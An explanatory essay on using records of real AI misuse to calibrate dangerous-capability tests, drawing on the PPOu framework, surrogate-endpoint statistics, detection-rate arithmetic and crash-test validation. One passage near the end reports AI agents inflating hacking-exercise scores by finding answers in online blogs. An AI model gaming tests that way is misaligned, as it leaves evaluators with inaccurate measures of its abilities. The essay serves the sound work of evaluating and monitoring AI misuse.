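# Using data on actual misuse to calibrate tests of what AI systems can do

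## The proposal to use misuse data as a measure of outcomes

Calibrating AI tests with misuse data means checking the predictions that analysts draw from laboratory tests against records of what people have done with AI systems, and correcting the predictions that were wrong. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test new models for abilities that could help criminals, terrorists or hostile states, above all in hacking and biology. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, for example, nobody can work out from that score alone how many companies will lose data to attackers who use the model, because that also depends on how many attackers try, whom they pick and how well the targets defend themselves.

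A performance test measures how well an AI system does a task under controlled conditions, using a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or exercises with known answers), a simulation or an experiment. The outcome is the real-world result of interest, such as successful attacks, money lost or people harmed. Researchers often use test scores as a proxy for the outcome, meaning a substitute for something they cannot measure directly. Calibration means adjusting test results so that the outcomes they predict match those that occur. In a hypothetical example, analysts infer from a model's scores that it will contribute to 500 successful attacks in a year, and investigators later count 100. The analysts would then correct their inference, hoping that the same correction will improve the forecast for the next model.

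Calibrating a test requires comparing its results with outcomes, which are hard to obtain for malicious use. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggested that records of actual misuse might be used instead. Josh Goldstein was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

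The paper mainly proposes a way to judge how likely bad actors are to use a given AI system, X, for a given malicious purpose, Y. The method is called PPOu, after its three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. The search for software weaknesses, which hackers exploit to break into computers, can illustrate all three.

At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether a model can help with a given misuse even once, usually by red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. If a red team gets the model to help exploit one software flaw, the misuse is plausible. A near miss may also count, since later fine-tuning or better tools could make the attempt succeed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different prompt might have brought out the ability.

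A model that succeeds once may not be a useful tool, so at the performance stage researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply X does Y. In Goldstein and Sastry's example, testers might discover that a model that seemed useful for exploiting flaws in general is best at one class of flaws in web applications. The testers also need a baseline, which could be existing specialist software, one person using that software, or a large team of people and machines. What matters to an attacker is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the best alternative tools. Usage varies, and according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word most commonly refers to any change in human performance attributable to AI access. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot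 to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result impressed policymakers, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have worked as well.

Observed use is evidence that people have used an AI system for a given harmful purpose outside the laboratory. It comes from AI companies that monitor their own users, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. An observed-use metric is a number computed from such evidence, for example confirmed misuse accounts per million accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their hacking operations, but could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

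### One sentence about proxies

Goldstein and Sastry make the proposal in a single sentence of their paper's discussion of performance testing, where they list ways such testing might improve, including better techniques for generalising from the laboratory to the field. They write that researchers could perhaps use "metrics from the observed use stage as a proxy for actual outcomes" and draw on these at the performance stage. They do not name a metric or a data set, or explain how a tester would use field data to alter a score. They then caution that the likelihood of misuse depends on defences as well as on the model, and that laboratory comparisons often leave defences out.

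The suggestion also goes slightly beyond the paper's framework. In a shorter brief for policymakers, published by Georgetown's CSET, the two authors explain that they assess the likelihood of misuse and leave its severity to other research, but an outcome such as money lost includes severity. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe benchmarks as proxies for evidence that is harder to obtain, such as data from observed use. Taken together, the two remarks make a test score a proxy for use, and use a proxy for harm. Use can stand in for harm only if the metric rises and falls with the harm itself.

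Misuse data is an indirect measure of outcomes, but Goldstein and Sastry regard benchmarks and experiments as flawed proxies too. A benchmark's questions may have appeared in a model's training data, or the model may exploit an accident of their design, such as the correct answer usually being the longest. Developers can also tune a model to a popular benchmark. Experiments with people come closer to real conditions, and a few have measured a real response directly. In one field experiment that the paper describes, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 American state legislators. Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only a few percentage points less often, which suggests that someone could use a language model to fake public opinion.

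Few malicious uses permit an experiment like that. A researcher would have to give a new model to a propaganda organisation to learn how much the organisation gains from it, or release an AI-designed biological agent to learn whether it works. Some milder substitutes exist, such as adding AI-written messages to the phishing drills that companies already run for their staff, but the decisive experiments would be unethical. The remaining evidence comes from cases in which attackers have actually used AI.

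### From capability to harm

A capable model does no damage until somebody tries to use it for harm. The attempt has to get past the provider's safeguards (its measures to refuse, block or ban harmful use) and past the target's defences, and even a successful intrusion may cost the victim little or a great deal. A simple product captures the later steps:

H = N × p × h

Here H is the total harm in a year, N the number of attempts, p the share that succeed and h the average harm from a success. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 2% and an average loss of $50,000 give a total of $1 million. If a better model doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the total doubles too. But other things tend to change. Defenders may use the same model to repair their software, which lowers p, or news of what the model can do may attract ten times as many attackers. Only part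 of the total is due to AI, since many of the attacks would have happened without it. The effect of the model is the difference between H with the model and H without it, but only one of these can be observed.

| Link in the chain | Data that observe it | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, red-teaming | Whether anyone will use the ability for harm |
| Attempted use | Providers' monitoring, criminal forums | Use of models that nobody monitors; usually also whether the attempt worked |
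| Successful use | Investigations of incidents; in imitation, trials with volunteers | Attacks that nobody discovers; often the part AI played. Volunteers are not attackers |
| Harm | Victims' reports, records of losses | Unreported losses; usually any trace of which model, if any, contributed |

Most observed-use metrics belong in the row for attempted use. A count of banned accounts, for example, helps estimate N but provides little information about p or h. Goldstein and Sastry encounter this difficulty with influence operations, where it is often hard to judge even whether a text is malicious without knowing who spread it and whom it affected. The records with the most information about harm can lack information about AI use. A company knows what a break-in cost, but may never learn whether the intruder used AI. A metric meant to calibrate tests of a particular model requires attribution,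 which means establishing whether AI contributed to an incident and, if so, which model.

### How well tests predict performance now

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Their chapter on cyberattacks gives several examples. One AI system placed in the top 3% in a hacking competition at high-school level but solved no challenges in a professional one. Results from tests in which a model reads a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. Most tests also cover isolated skills, whereas an attack is a long sequence of steps. Those scores date from 2025 and newer models will probably do better, but a higher score on the same exercises would not by itself show that the skill transfers to real attacks.

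Biology offers a more direct comparison, because researchers there have tested novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models, whose safety classifiers were turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. Models of that period already outscored experts on biology benchmarks, yet only 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with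 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with a real benefit, but hardly with one as large as the benchmark scores had led people to expect.

In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computational problems as those with only the internet. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the ability that a benchmark measures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also cites later work in which newer models accurately guided users through a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, so the trial's result may not hold for current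 systems.

Tests can overstate or understate what AI models can do, so applying a standard discount to the scores would not calibrate them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, which inflates scores, while an incidental failure in the test environment can hide an ability that the model has. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that one narrow, recurring failure can make an AI agent nearly useless in practice even as its overall score rises. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials with human participants overstate or understate real-world effects. For instance, about 40% of participants never uploaded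 an image to the models, though this might have helped them troubleshoot, and a determined attacker might have learned to do it.

Evaluators have begun to treat the gap between test results and real-world outcomes as something they should report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, asks them to state how measured performance is linked to real-world consequences and where that link is uncertain. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which covers effects on ordinary users rather than misuse, describes capability as a poor proxy for human impact because models with similar scores can affect people quite differently. Reporting uncertainty about the link helps readers, but it doesn't provide outcome data for calibrating the tests.

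### What observed use adds, and where it falls short

Data on actual misuse can show that laboratory tests target the wrong threat, which no refinement of those tests would reveal. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

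They propose to sort observed use by application, actor and frequency, and illustrate this with a scenario in which testers worry that terrorists will use a language model to devise dangerous chemicals. Observed use might reveal a different application, with the terrorists using the model to plan the logistics of an attack and never asking it about chemistry. It might also reveal a different actor, such as a state with little chemical expertise. Frequency matters because one person who asks once poses a very different risk from dozens of groups that routinely ask and follow up. For calibration, the application and actor have to match the test before frequency is useful. A count of terrorists who use AI for logistics cannot correct a chemistry test, and a success rate measured on novices is the wrong value of p for a state laboratory.

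Goldstein and Sastry admit that the evidence is incomplete, but the larger problem is that it may be unrepresentative. Many misuses go undetected, and if they differ systematically from the detected ones, the analysis suffers from a selection effect that collecting more cases of the same kind may not fix. The detection rate, the share of real misuse cases that a monitor finds, can also change over time. Bengio and colleagues point out that a recorded rise in cyberattacks may reflect help from AI or merely better detection. No third party verifies that AI companies catch the misuse they look for.

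The proposal also faces an ethical objection. Data on actual use accumulate only after release, when the public already bears the risk, and the people who may be harmed often have no say in the decision to release. Goldstein and Sastry treat the question of who should decide as unsettled.

Goldstein and Sastry's remaining worry, which they call projection, is that misuse of today's system may be a poor guide to misuse of the next one. Criminals who ignored an earlier model may adopt its successor, and the successor may work where the earlier one failed. This problem is central to calibration, which uses data from old models to correct tests of new ones. They suggest expert forecasting as a partial remedy, but note its mixed record on AI.

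In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial of AI assistance, including virologists, biosecurity specialists and forecasters with strong track records. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Their median estimate of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they were told to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with slightly more than double the risk, but they had no count of AI-assisted outbreaks to check that ratio against.

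## When use data can stand in for harm

Medical researchers have used proxies for decades, sometimes with fatal results. A trial of a heart drug would ideally count deaths, but these can take years to accumulate, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call the quicker measure a surrogate endpoint and the result that matters to patients the true endpoint. For a new AI model, data on misuse would be the surrogate endpoint and harm would be the true endpoint.

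In the well-known Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs that improved a proxy for the risk of sudden death more than doubled mortality. Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing them with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) note in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* that American regulators had approved both drugs for their effect on heart rhythm.

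### Prentice's criterion

In the year of the trial's preliminary report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A proxy counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the proxy is also a valid way of testing whether it affects the true endpoint. Buyse and colleagues set out four conditions for checking this. Z is the treatment, S the surrogate, T the true endpoint and f a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given":

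- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment changes the true endpoint.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate helps to predict the true endpoint.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): for anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The last condition is the main criterion, and the heart drugs appear not to have met it. Unless a steadier heartbeat is itself dangerous, patients who took the drug must have faced a different risk from untreated patients whose heartbeats were equally steady.

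For AI misuse, let C be a model's capability, U the observed use and H the harm. The criterion becomes:

f(H | U, C) = f(H | U)

Data on misuse can stand in for harm only if two models with the same amount of misuse have the same likely harm, even when one is far more capable. Capability may still influence how many people misuse a model.

The criterion fails when a stronger model makes each use more damaging as well as more common. Suppose that monitors count every attempt, so that U equals N in the product H = N × p × h. Expected harm is then:

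E[H | N, C] = N × p(C) × h(C)

Here p(C) and h(C) are the success rate and the harm per success for a model of capability C. The criterion holds only if p × h is the same for every model. In a hypothetical example, people make 100 attempts with a weaker model, and 2% succeed at a cost of $50,000 each, for a total of $100,000. An analyst concludes that an attempt costs $1,000 on average. People then make 200 attempts with a stronger model, and the analyst predicts $200,000 in losses. But 4% of these attempts succeed, at $100,000 each, so the true total is $800,000, and the analyst has missed three-quarters of the harm despite counting the attempts exactly. The analyst could let the cost of an attempt vary with the model's test score, but that requires knowing how scores translate into damage, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

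Harm can also change in ways the proxy does not capture. Prentice cites a cancer treatment that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects. Similarly, an AI model might help defenders repair their software, which reduces harm but not the number of attempts. People might also run a copy of the model on their own computers, where nobody counts what they do. An analyst can allow for such effects only after identifying them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

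Even if the whole effect on an outcome passes through a proxy, the proxy may mislead when something unobserved influences both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that estimates that ignore such a common cause can be too high. A war, for instance, might increase both the number of state hackers who use AI and the damage they do by other means. An analyst who overlooked the war would attribute too much of the damage to AI-assisted attempts, and so overestimate the harm from a model that attracts more of them.

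### Deciding what to count

The definition of a misuse case affects whether the criterion can hold. Prentice discusses a similar problem in breast-cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The category had to be broad enough that women outside it had very little risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A definition that meets one requirement may easily fail the other.

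The same tension arises with confirmed misuse. If analysts count every suspicious question, they mix idle curiosity with serious attacks, and the average harm per case depends on the mix each model attracts. If they count only completed attacks, they leave out partial help that may have done damage. Prentice suggests also recording the nature of a cancer recurrence and its associated risk when a yes-or-no measure is too crude. Analysts of AI misuse could likewise record how far each attacker got and what damage followed, though a company that bans an account seldom learns how the attack ended.

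A proxy that works for one comparison may not work for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a count of fraud accounts might be adequate for comparing how well two models write persuasive messages, but useless for comparing how well they find software flaws.

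Prentice's definition concerns whether a treatment has any effect, but calibration also requires the size of the effect. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a similar difference between drug regulators, who mainly ask whether a treatment works, and the bodies that pay for it, which need to know how much patients gain. The paper cites a comparison of 185 trials in which those using surrogates reported treatment effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than those using the outcomes that matter to patients. A misuse metric could therefore correctly show whether losses are rising or falling and still lead to a poor estimate of their size.

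### Checking a proxy across many models

Prentice's main criterion is also hard to confirm with data. Researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they adjust for the surrogate, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

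Buyse and colleagues instead compare many trials to see how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint. Let a be a trial's effect on the surrogate and b its effect on the true endpoint. In its simplest form, their measure is the squared correlation between the two:

R²(trial) = cov(a, b)² / (var(a) × var(b))

Here cov (covariance) measures how much two quantities vary together, and var (variance) measures how much each varies across trials. A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the true endpoint. R²(individual) separately measures how closely the two endpoints agree among patients after adjusting for treatment and trial. Buyse stresses in *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Meta-Analyses of Individual Patient Data* that a surrogate should predict a treatment's effect on the true endpoint, not merely correlate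 with it.

Buyse and colleagues applied the method to two proxies. In advanced ovarian cancer, they tested whether the time until the disease progressed could stand in for survival. Four trials were too few for the analysis, so they treated hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, which brought the total to 50. The trial-level R² was about 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89, and they accepted the proxy. For an eye disease, they tested whether the change in vision at six months could stand in for the change at one year. Across 36 hospitals, the corresponding figures were 0.69 and 0.48, and they rejected the proxy.

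Researchers could treat each past AI model as a trial. They would estimate how much its release changed the misuse metric and how much it changed harm, then see whether models with a larger effect on the metric also had a larger effect on harm. They would still have to measure the harm from earlier models before the metric could stand in for the harm from a new one. Because developers don't assign models to attackers at random, each estimated effect may also include the effects of other changes around the time of release.

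Data from only a few models would be weak evidence. Suppose a study of five models found a correlation of 0.90 between the effects on misuse and the effects on harm. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.99. With 50 independent models, it would run from about 0.83 to 0.94. The German health agency IQWiG, whose rules Weir and Taylor summarise, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of this interval is at least 0.85. With five models, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.99 to meet that standard, and a correlation of 0.90 across 50 models would fall just short of it.

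Related models provide less information than their number suggests. Five successive versions from one company often share training data, safeguards and monitoring staff, so they are not five separate tests of the proxy. The versions also come out in sequence, so if capability and recorded attacks both rise from year to year, the two will correlate across versions even if neither affects the other. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, the software fitted their full model in all 500 runs when there were 50 trials with large differences between them, but in only 44% of runs when there were ten similar trials.

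Analysts could copy the hospital approach by splitting the data on each AI model by country or industry. This might show whether the countries or industries where misuse rose more after a model's release also had a larger rise in harm. But it would not show whether that relation holds for a more capable model, because they all received the same one. Crash-test ratings and scores for software flaws are easier to check, because there are many car models and thousands of flaws to compare.

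If the proxy tracks harm imperfectly, analysts can still ask how large a change in it would be informative. Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on a surrogate that lets researchers infer an effect on the true endpoint. In a hypothetical case, harm reliably increased after past model releases only when confirmed misuse rose by more than 30%. A 10% rise after the next release would then be too small to support a conclusion about harm.

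### Combining several measures

A single misuse count leaves out a lot, so analysts might combine it with other evidence. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to do this for outcomes that take years to appear, such as the effect of job training on employment. They use one older data set with the short-term measures and the eventual outcome, and a newer experiment with only the short-term measures. From the older data they estimate

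μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the long-term outcome, S the set of short-term measures and X the characteristics that people had before treatment. The result, μ, is the surrogate index: a prediction of the long-term outcome. They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment and compare the treated group with the control group. In the simplest linear version with two measures, the estimated effect is

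effect on Y = γ₁ × effect on S₁ + γ₂ × effect on S₂

where the weights γ₁ and γ₂ come from the older data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial of a job-training programme in California, with nine years of results. They treated the long-term outcomes in one county, Riverside, as unknown and derived the weights from 13,725 people in three other places. The programme had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. A surrogate index using the first six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would persist gave 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure, because the benefit faded.

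A misuse index could work similarly. Suppose that in data on earlier models, each additional confirmed misuse account is associated with $20,000 in losses, and each additional confirmed break-in with $300,000 (these numbers are invented). If a new model led to 10 more confirmed accounts and 2 more confirmed break-ins, the index would predict $800,000 in additional losses (10 × $20,000 + 2 × $300,000).

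Several measures used together can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a proxy for sales. Clicks may predict sales well while the advertisements are informative, but they become misleading when the advertiser switches to clickbait. Also measuring the time visitors spend on the website reduces the error. Similarly, news about a powerful AI model might attract many curious people who ask about hacking and do nothing further. Looking for evidence of follow-through, such as repeated use or a confirmed victim, would keep these people from inflating the estimate of harm.

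The estimate is valid only under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: people who receive the treatment are comparable with those who do not, after adjusting for characteristics recorded beforehand. Random assignment ensures this. Attackers choose their own AI models, and the more skilled ones may adopt new models first.
- Surrogacy: the measures together satisfy Prentice's main criterion, so the treatment has no further bearing on the outcome.
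- Comparability: the short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old and new data. The new values must also lie within the range of the old ones.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two versions of the same requirement, that the relation between proxy and outcome must hold across treated and control groups for surrogacy and across data sets for comparability. Comparability is a precise statement of the worry that Goldstein and Sastry call projection. A relation that analysts learned from chatbots would have to hold for systems that can carry out much of an attack themselves. A level of misuse that no earlier model reached would also be outside the range of the data.

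Athey and colleagues prove that analysts cannot test the three assumptions together with data of this kind. Analysts can check the assumptions later if the long-term outcomes arrive. Until then, if surrogacy fails, the true effect could in principle be anything, unless the outcome has a limited range or analysts can put a limit on the effect that bypasses the measures. If they assume that this direct effect is never larger than c, the estimate can be wrong by at most c times a factor between 0 and 1, which they can calculate from the data. Such a limit may be reasonable for credit-card fraud, but it is much harder to justify for a rare attack that could kill thousands of people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) modifies the method to deal with unobserved common causes, but the modified method also requires assumptions.

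Online companies have more opportunity than AI safety researchers to test such methods, since large platforms run thousands of experiments a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts, mostly from 15 such companies. The experts found that surrogate indices perform well only among experiments of the same class, so an index for changes to notifications may mislead when a company changes how it ranks content. To learn the weights from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index. Likewise, a misuse index with five measures would need at least five earlier models with known harms, and considerably more for a precise result.

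The experts were more optimistic about using proxies to predict the direction of effects. In 95% of experiments at Netflix, staff would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Simple proxies were often hard to improve on, and managers trusted them more than complicated indices. A basic misuse count might therefore help a company decide whether to tighten its safeguards, even if nobody can reliably estimate losses from it. But the Netflix figure comes from controlled experiments in which staff eventually saw the longer-term result, and companies studying misuse rarely have either advantage.

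### Why a real relation can look weak

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that the long experiments companies learn from are unrepresentative. Teams tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so the experiments that continue have more moderate results. AI developers may create a similar distortion if they hold back models that look especially dangerous. The released models then have a narrow range of capability, which reduces the correlation between test scores and outcomes even if the underlying relation is strong.

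Statisticians call this range restriction. Let R be the correlation across all models, r the correlation among the released ones, and u the standard deviation of test scores among the released models divided by that among all models. If the relation is linear, with equal scatter throughout, then:

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

The formula for recovering the original correlation is:

R = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

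Random measurement error weakens the correlation further, an effect called attenuation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. If test scores have reliability q₁, outcome data have reliability q₂, and the correlation without measurement error is r, the observed correlation is r × √(q₁ × q₂). Analysts correct for the error by dividing the observed correlation by √(q₁ × q₂).

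Suppose the correlation between capability and true outcomes is 0.80 across all models, and scores vary half as much among released models as among all models (u = 0.5). Range restriction alone reduces the correlation to 0.55. If reliability within the released group is 0.8 for test scores and 0.5 for outcomes, the analyst observes a correlation of only 0.55 × √0.40, or about 0.35. Test scores then appear to explain just 12% of the variation in outcomes, although capability explains 64% of the variation in true outcomes across all models. Correcting first for measurement error and then for range restriction restores the correlation to 0.80.

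These corrections require information that analysts of misuse seldom have. If the analyst in the example had to guess the reliability of the outcome data, a guess of 0.3 would give a corrected correlation of 0.90, and a guess of 0.7 would give 0.73. The range correction also assumes that we can predict how unreleased models would behave from data on released ones, which is doubtful if new kinds of harm become possible above some level of capability. If the sample contains only five models, the observed correlation of 0.35 is so uncertain that correcting it may just magnify the error.

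Test errors are often systematic, in which case the attenuation formula does not apply. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists several examples. Some AI agents raised their scores on hacking exercises by finding the answers in online blogs. In a different set of tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for one Claude model. Evaluators also sometimes record a refusal as a failure, although a model that declines to attack a computer may be capable of doing so, and the score then reflects safeguards as well as capability.

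Errors can even make a proxy and an outcome look related when they are not. Sigerson and colleagues note that, in comparisons across many experiments, random errors in the two tend to move together because both are measured on the same users. Randomly reshuffling which users received the treatment removes any true effect, yet the estimated effects remain correlated. Something similar might happen with AI if investigators searched harder for incidents involving a model because it had a high test score. The additional incidents would make the test look more predictive than it is. One remedy from online experiments is to divide users into two random halves and compare the proxy in one half with the outcome in the other. Splitting accounts this way would remove chance errors, but it would not help if investigators searched both halves more thoroughly.

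### What a count of confirmed cases measures

Before a misuse case enters the data, it has to get past the provider's safeguards and then come to the attention of a monitor. If the provider counts only misuse that its safeguards did not block, then:

confirmed misuse = attempts × share not blocked × detection rate

The following figures for two imaginary models are invented, with all counts per million accounts.

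| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Share not blocked | 100% | 20% |
| Misuse that gets through | 200 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 50% |
| Confirmed cases | 40 | 20 |
| Undetected misuse | 160 | 20 |

The count for Model B is half that for Model A, although the same number of people tried to misuse each model. The counts also understate the difference that safeguards made, since the amount of misuse that got through fell by four-fifths. Neither count measures capability, which is not in the formula, so Model B could be much more or much less capable than Model A and still have 20 cases.

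An analyst who knows the detection rate can correct part of the distortion. Dividing Model A's 40 cases by 0.2 gives 200 instances of misuse that got through, and dividing Model B's 20 cases by 0.5 gives 40. Dividing those results by the share of attempts that were not blocked gives 200 attempts for each model. But if Model B's detection rate were known only to lie between 25% and 100%, its 20 cases could represent anywhere from 20 to 80 instances of misuse.

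One way to estimate the detection rate is to compare two independent searches. Suppose outside investigators find 50 cases involving Model A, 10 of which the provider's monitor had already caught. This suggests the monitor detects about 20% of all cases, so if it has caught 40 overall, the total is about 200. The method fails if both searches tend to find the same careless attackers. If the monitor had already caught 25 of the 50 outside cases, the apparent detection rate would be 50% and the estimated total only 80, even if both searches had missed many skilled attackers.

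How a provider defines misuse matters just as much. Model B's provider might reasonably count the 160 blocked attempts too, which would raise its total from 20 to 180 and make the model appear more than four times as prone to misuse as Model A. The number of accounts can also change the result. If a million ordinary users and no additional attackers joined Model A, its rate would fall from 40 to 20 confirmed cases per million accounts, even though the amount of misuse had not fallen.

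Safeguards can reverse the apparent relation between capability and harm. If developers protect their most capable models most carefully, high test scores may go together with low misuse counts. Suppose each misuse that gets through causes $5,000 of harm with Model A and $50,000 with the more capable Model B. If there are 200 confirmed cases with Model A and 40 with Model B, the harm is $1 million for Model A and $2 million for Model B, twice as much from one-fifth as many cases. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the proxy but worsens the outcome, as the heart drugs did.

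The counts also become less reliable if companies have a reason to lower them. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that might find that people who are active after seven days tend to still be active after sixty. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, early activity may rise without the lasting interest that used to come with it. A regulator that rewarded AI companies for low misuse counts would risk a similar problem. Model A's provider could match Model B's count of 20 by cutting its detection rate from 20% to 10%, while all 200 attempts still got through.

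## How crash tests and software-flaw scores were checked against field data

Researchers have compared crash-test and software-flaw scores with real-world outcomes. They had better data than analysts of AI misuse have, but they still needed careful study designs to get usable answers.

### Crash ratings and driver deaths

Since 1979 the US government's New Car Assessment Program has crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, with belted dummies in the front seats. Instruments measure the impact on each dummy's head, the force on its chest and the load on its thigh bones. In the early 1990s, Congress asked NHTSA, the agency that runs the program, whether the results predicted deaths and injuries on the road. Researchers had tried to find out before, with little success. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, gives two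 reasons. Until belt laws spread, there were too few serious crashes with people belted as the dummies were, and a car's death rate depends heavily on who drives it.

For every million registered cars, the annual number of deaths ranged from 60 in one Volvo model to 520 in the Chevrolet Corvette. Kahane thought it very unlikely that one car was nine times as dangerous as another, and attributed most of the gap to the drivers. Adjusting for drivers' age and sex and for car size reduced the differences but left some that made no sense. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially the same car as the Toyota Corolla, yet its adjusted risk was over a third higher. Modern figures have the same problem. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* notes that the two-wheel-drive and four-wheel-drive versions of a car share a safety rating but have separate death rates,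 because how and where people drive them matters.

The death rate combines two quantities:

deaths per car = crashes per car × deaths per crash

A crash test provides information only about how likely a driver is to die once a crash happens. Kahane isolated this risk by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars were in the same crash, so differences in how often they crash cancel out when the two are compared. One driver may have been below the speed limit and the other drunk and speeding on the wrong side of the road, but their earlier driving has almost no bearing on which of them survives the collision. That depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, how much each car weighs, and the age and sex of the drivers.

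Kahane used formulas fitted to real collisions to adjust for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex. The adjustments can be large. For collisions between 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars and 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, the formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men.

The main data set contained 396 collisions in which both drivers wore belts, at least one of them died, and both cars closely matched models that NHTSA had tested. In 125 of the collisions, one car had exceeded 56 g of chest force in the test and the other had not. In the cars with the worse scores 80 drivers died, although the formulas predicted only 68.2 deaths. In the cars with the better scores 74 died, against a predicted 77.6. The reduction in risk for the better cars was therefore:

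1 − (74 / 80) / (77.6 / 68.2) = 19%

A weighted combination of all the measurements did better, with a 26% reduction across 117 collisions. However, Kahane had chosen the weights to fit these same collisions, which probably makes the reduction look larger than it is. Overall, he concluded that a driver in a car with acceptable scores had a 15% to 25% lower risk of death than one in a car of equal weight with poor scores. Since every collision in the data killed someone, the study can estimate relative risk but not how many deaths a good score prevents.

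In the study, cars with exceptionally good scores were not significantly safer than cars with average ones, so assuming that every extra test point saves the same number of lives would have overstated the value of a top score. The load on the dummy's thigh bones also predicted death, although leg injuries alone seldom kill. Kahane's partial explanation is that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. If so, a manufacturer could make thigh load a worse predictor of death by protecting only the dummy's legs.

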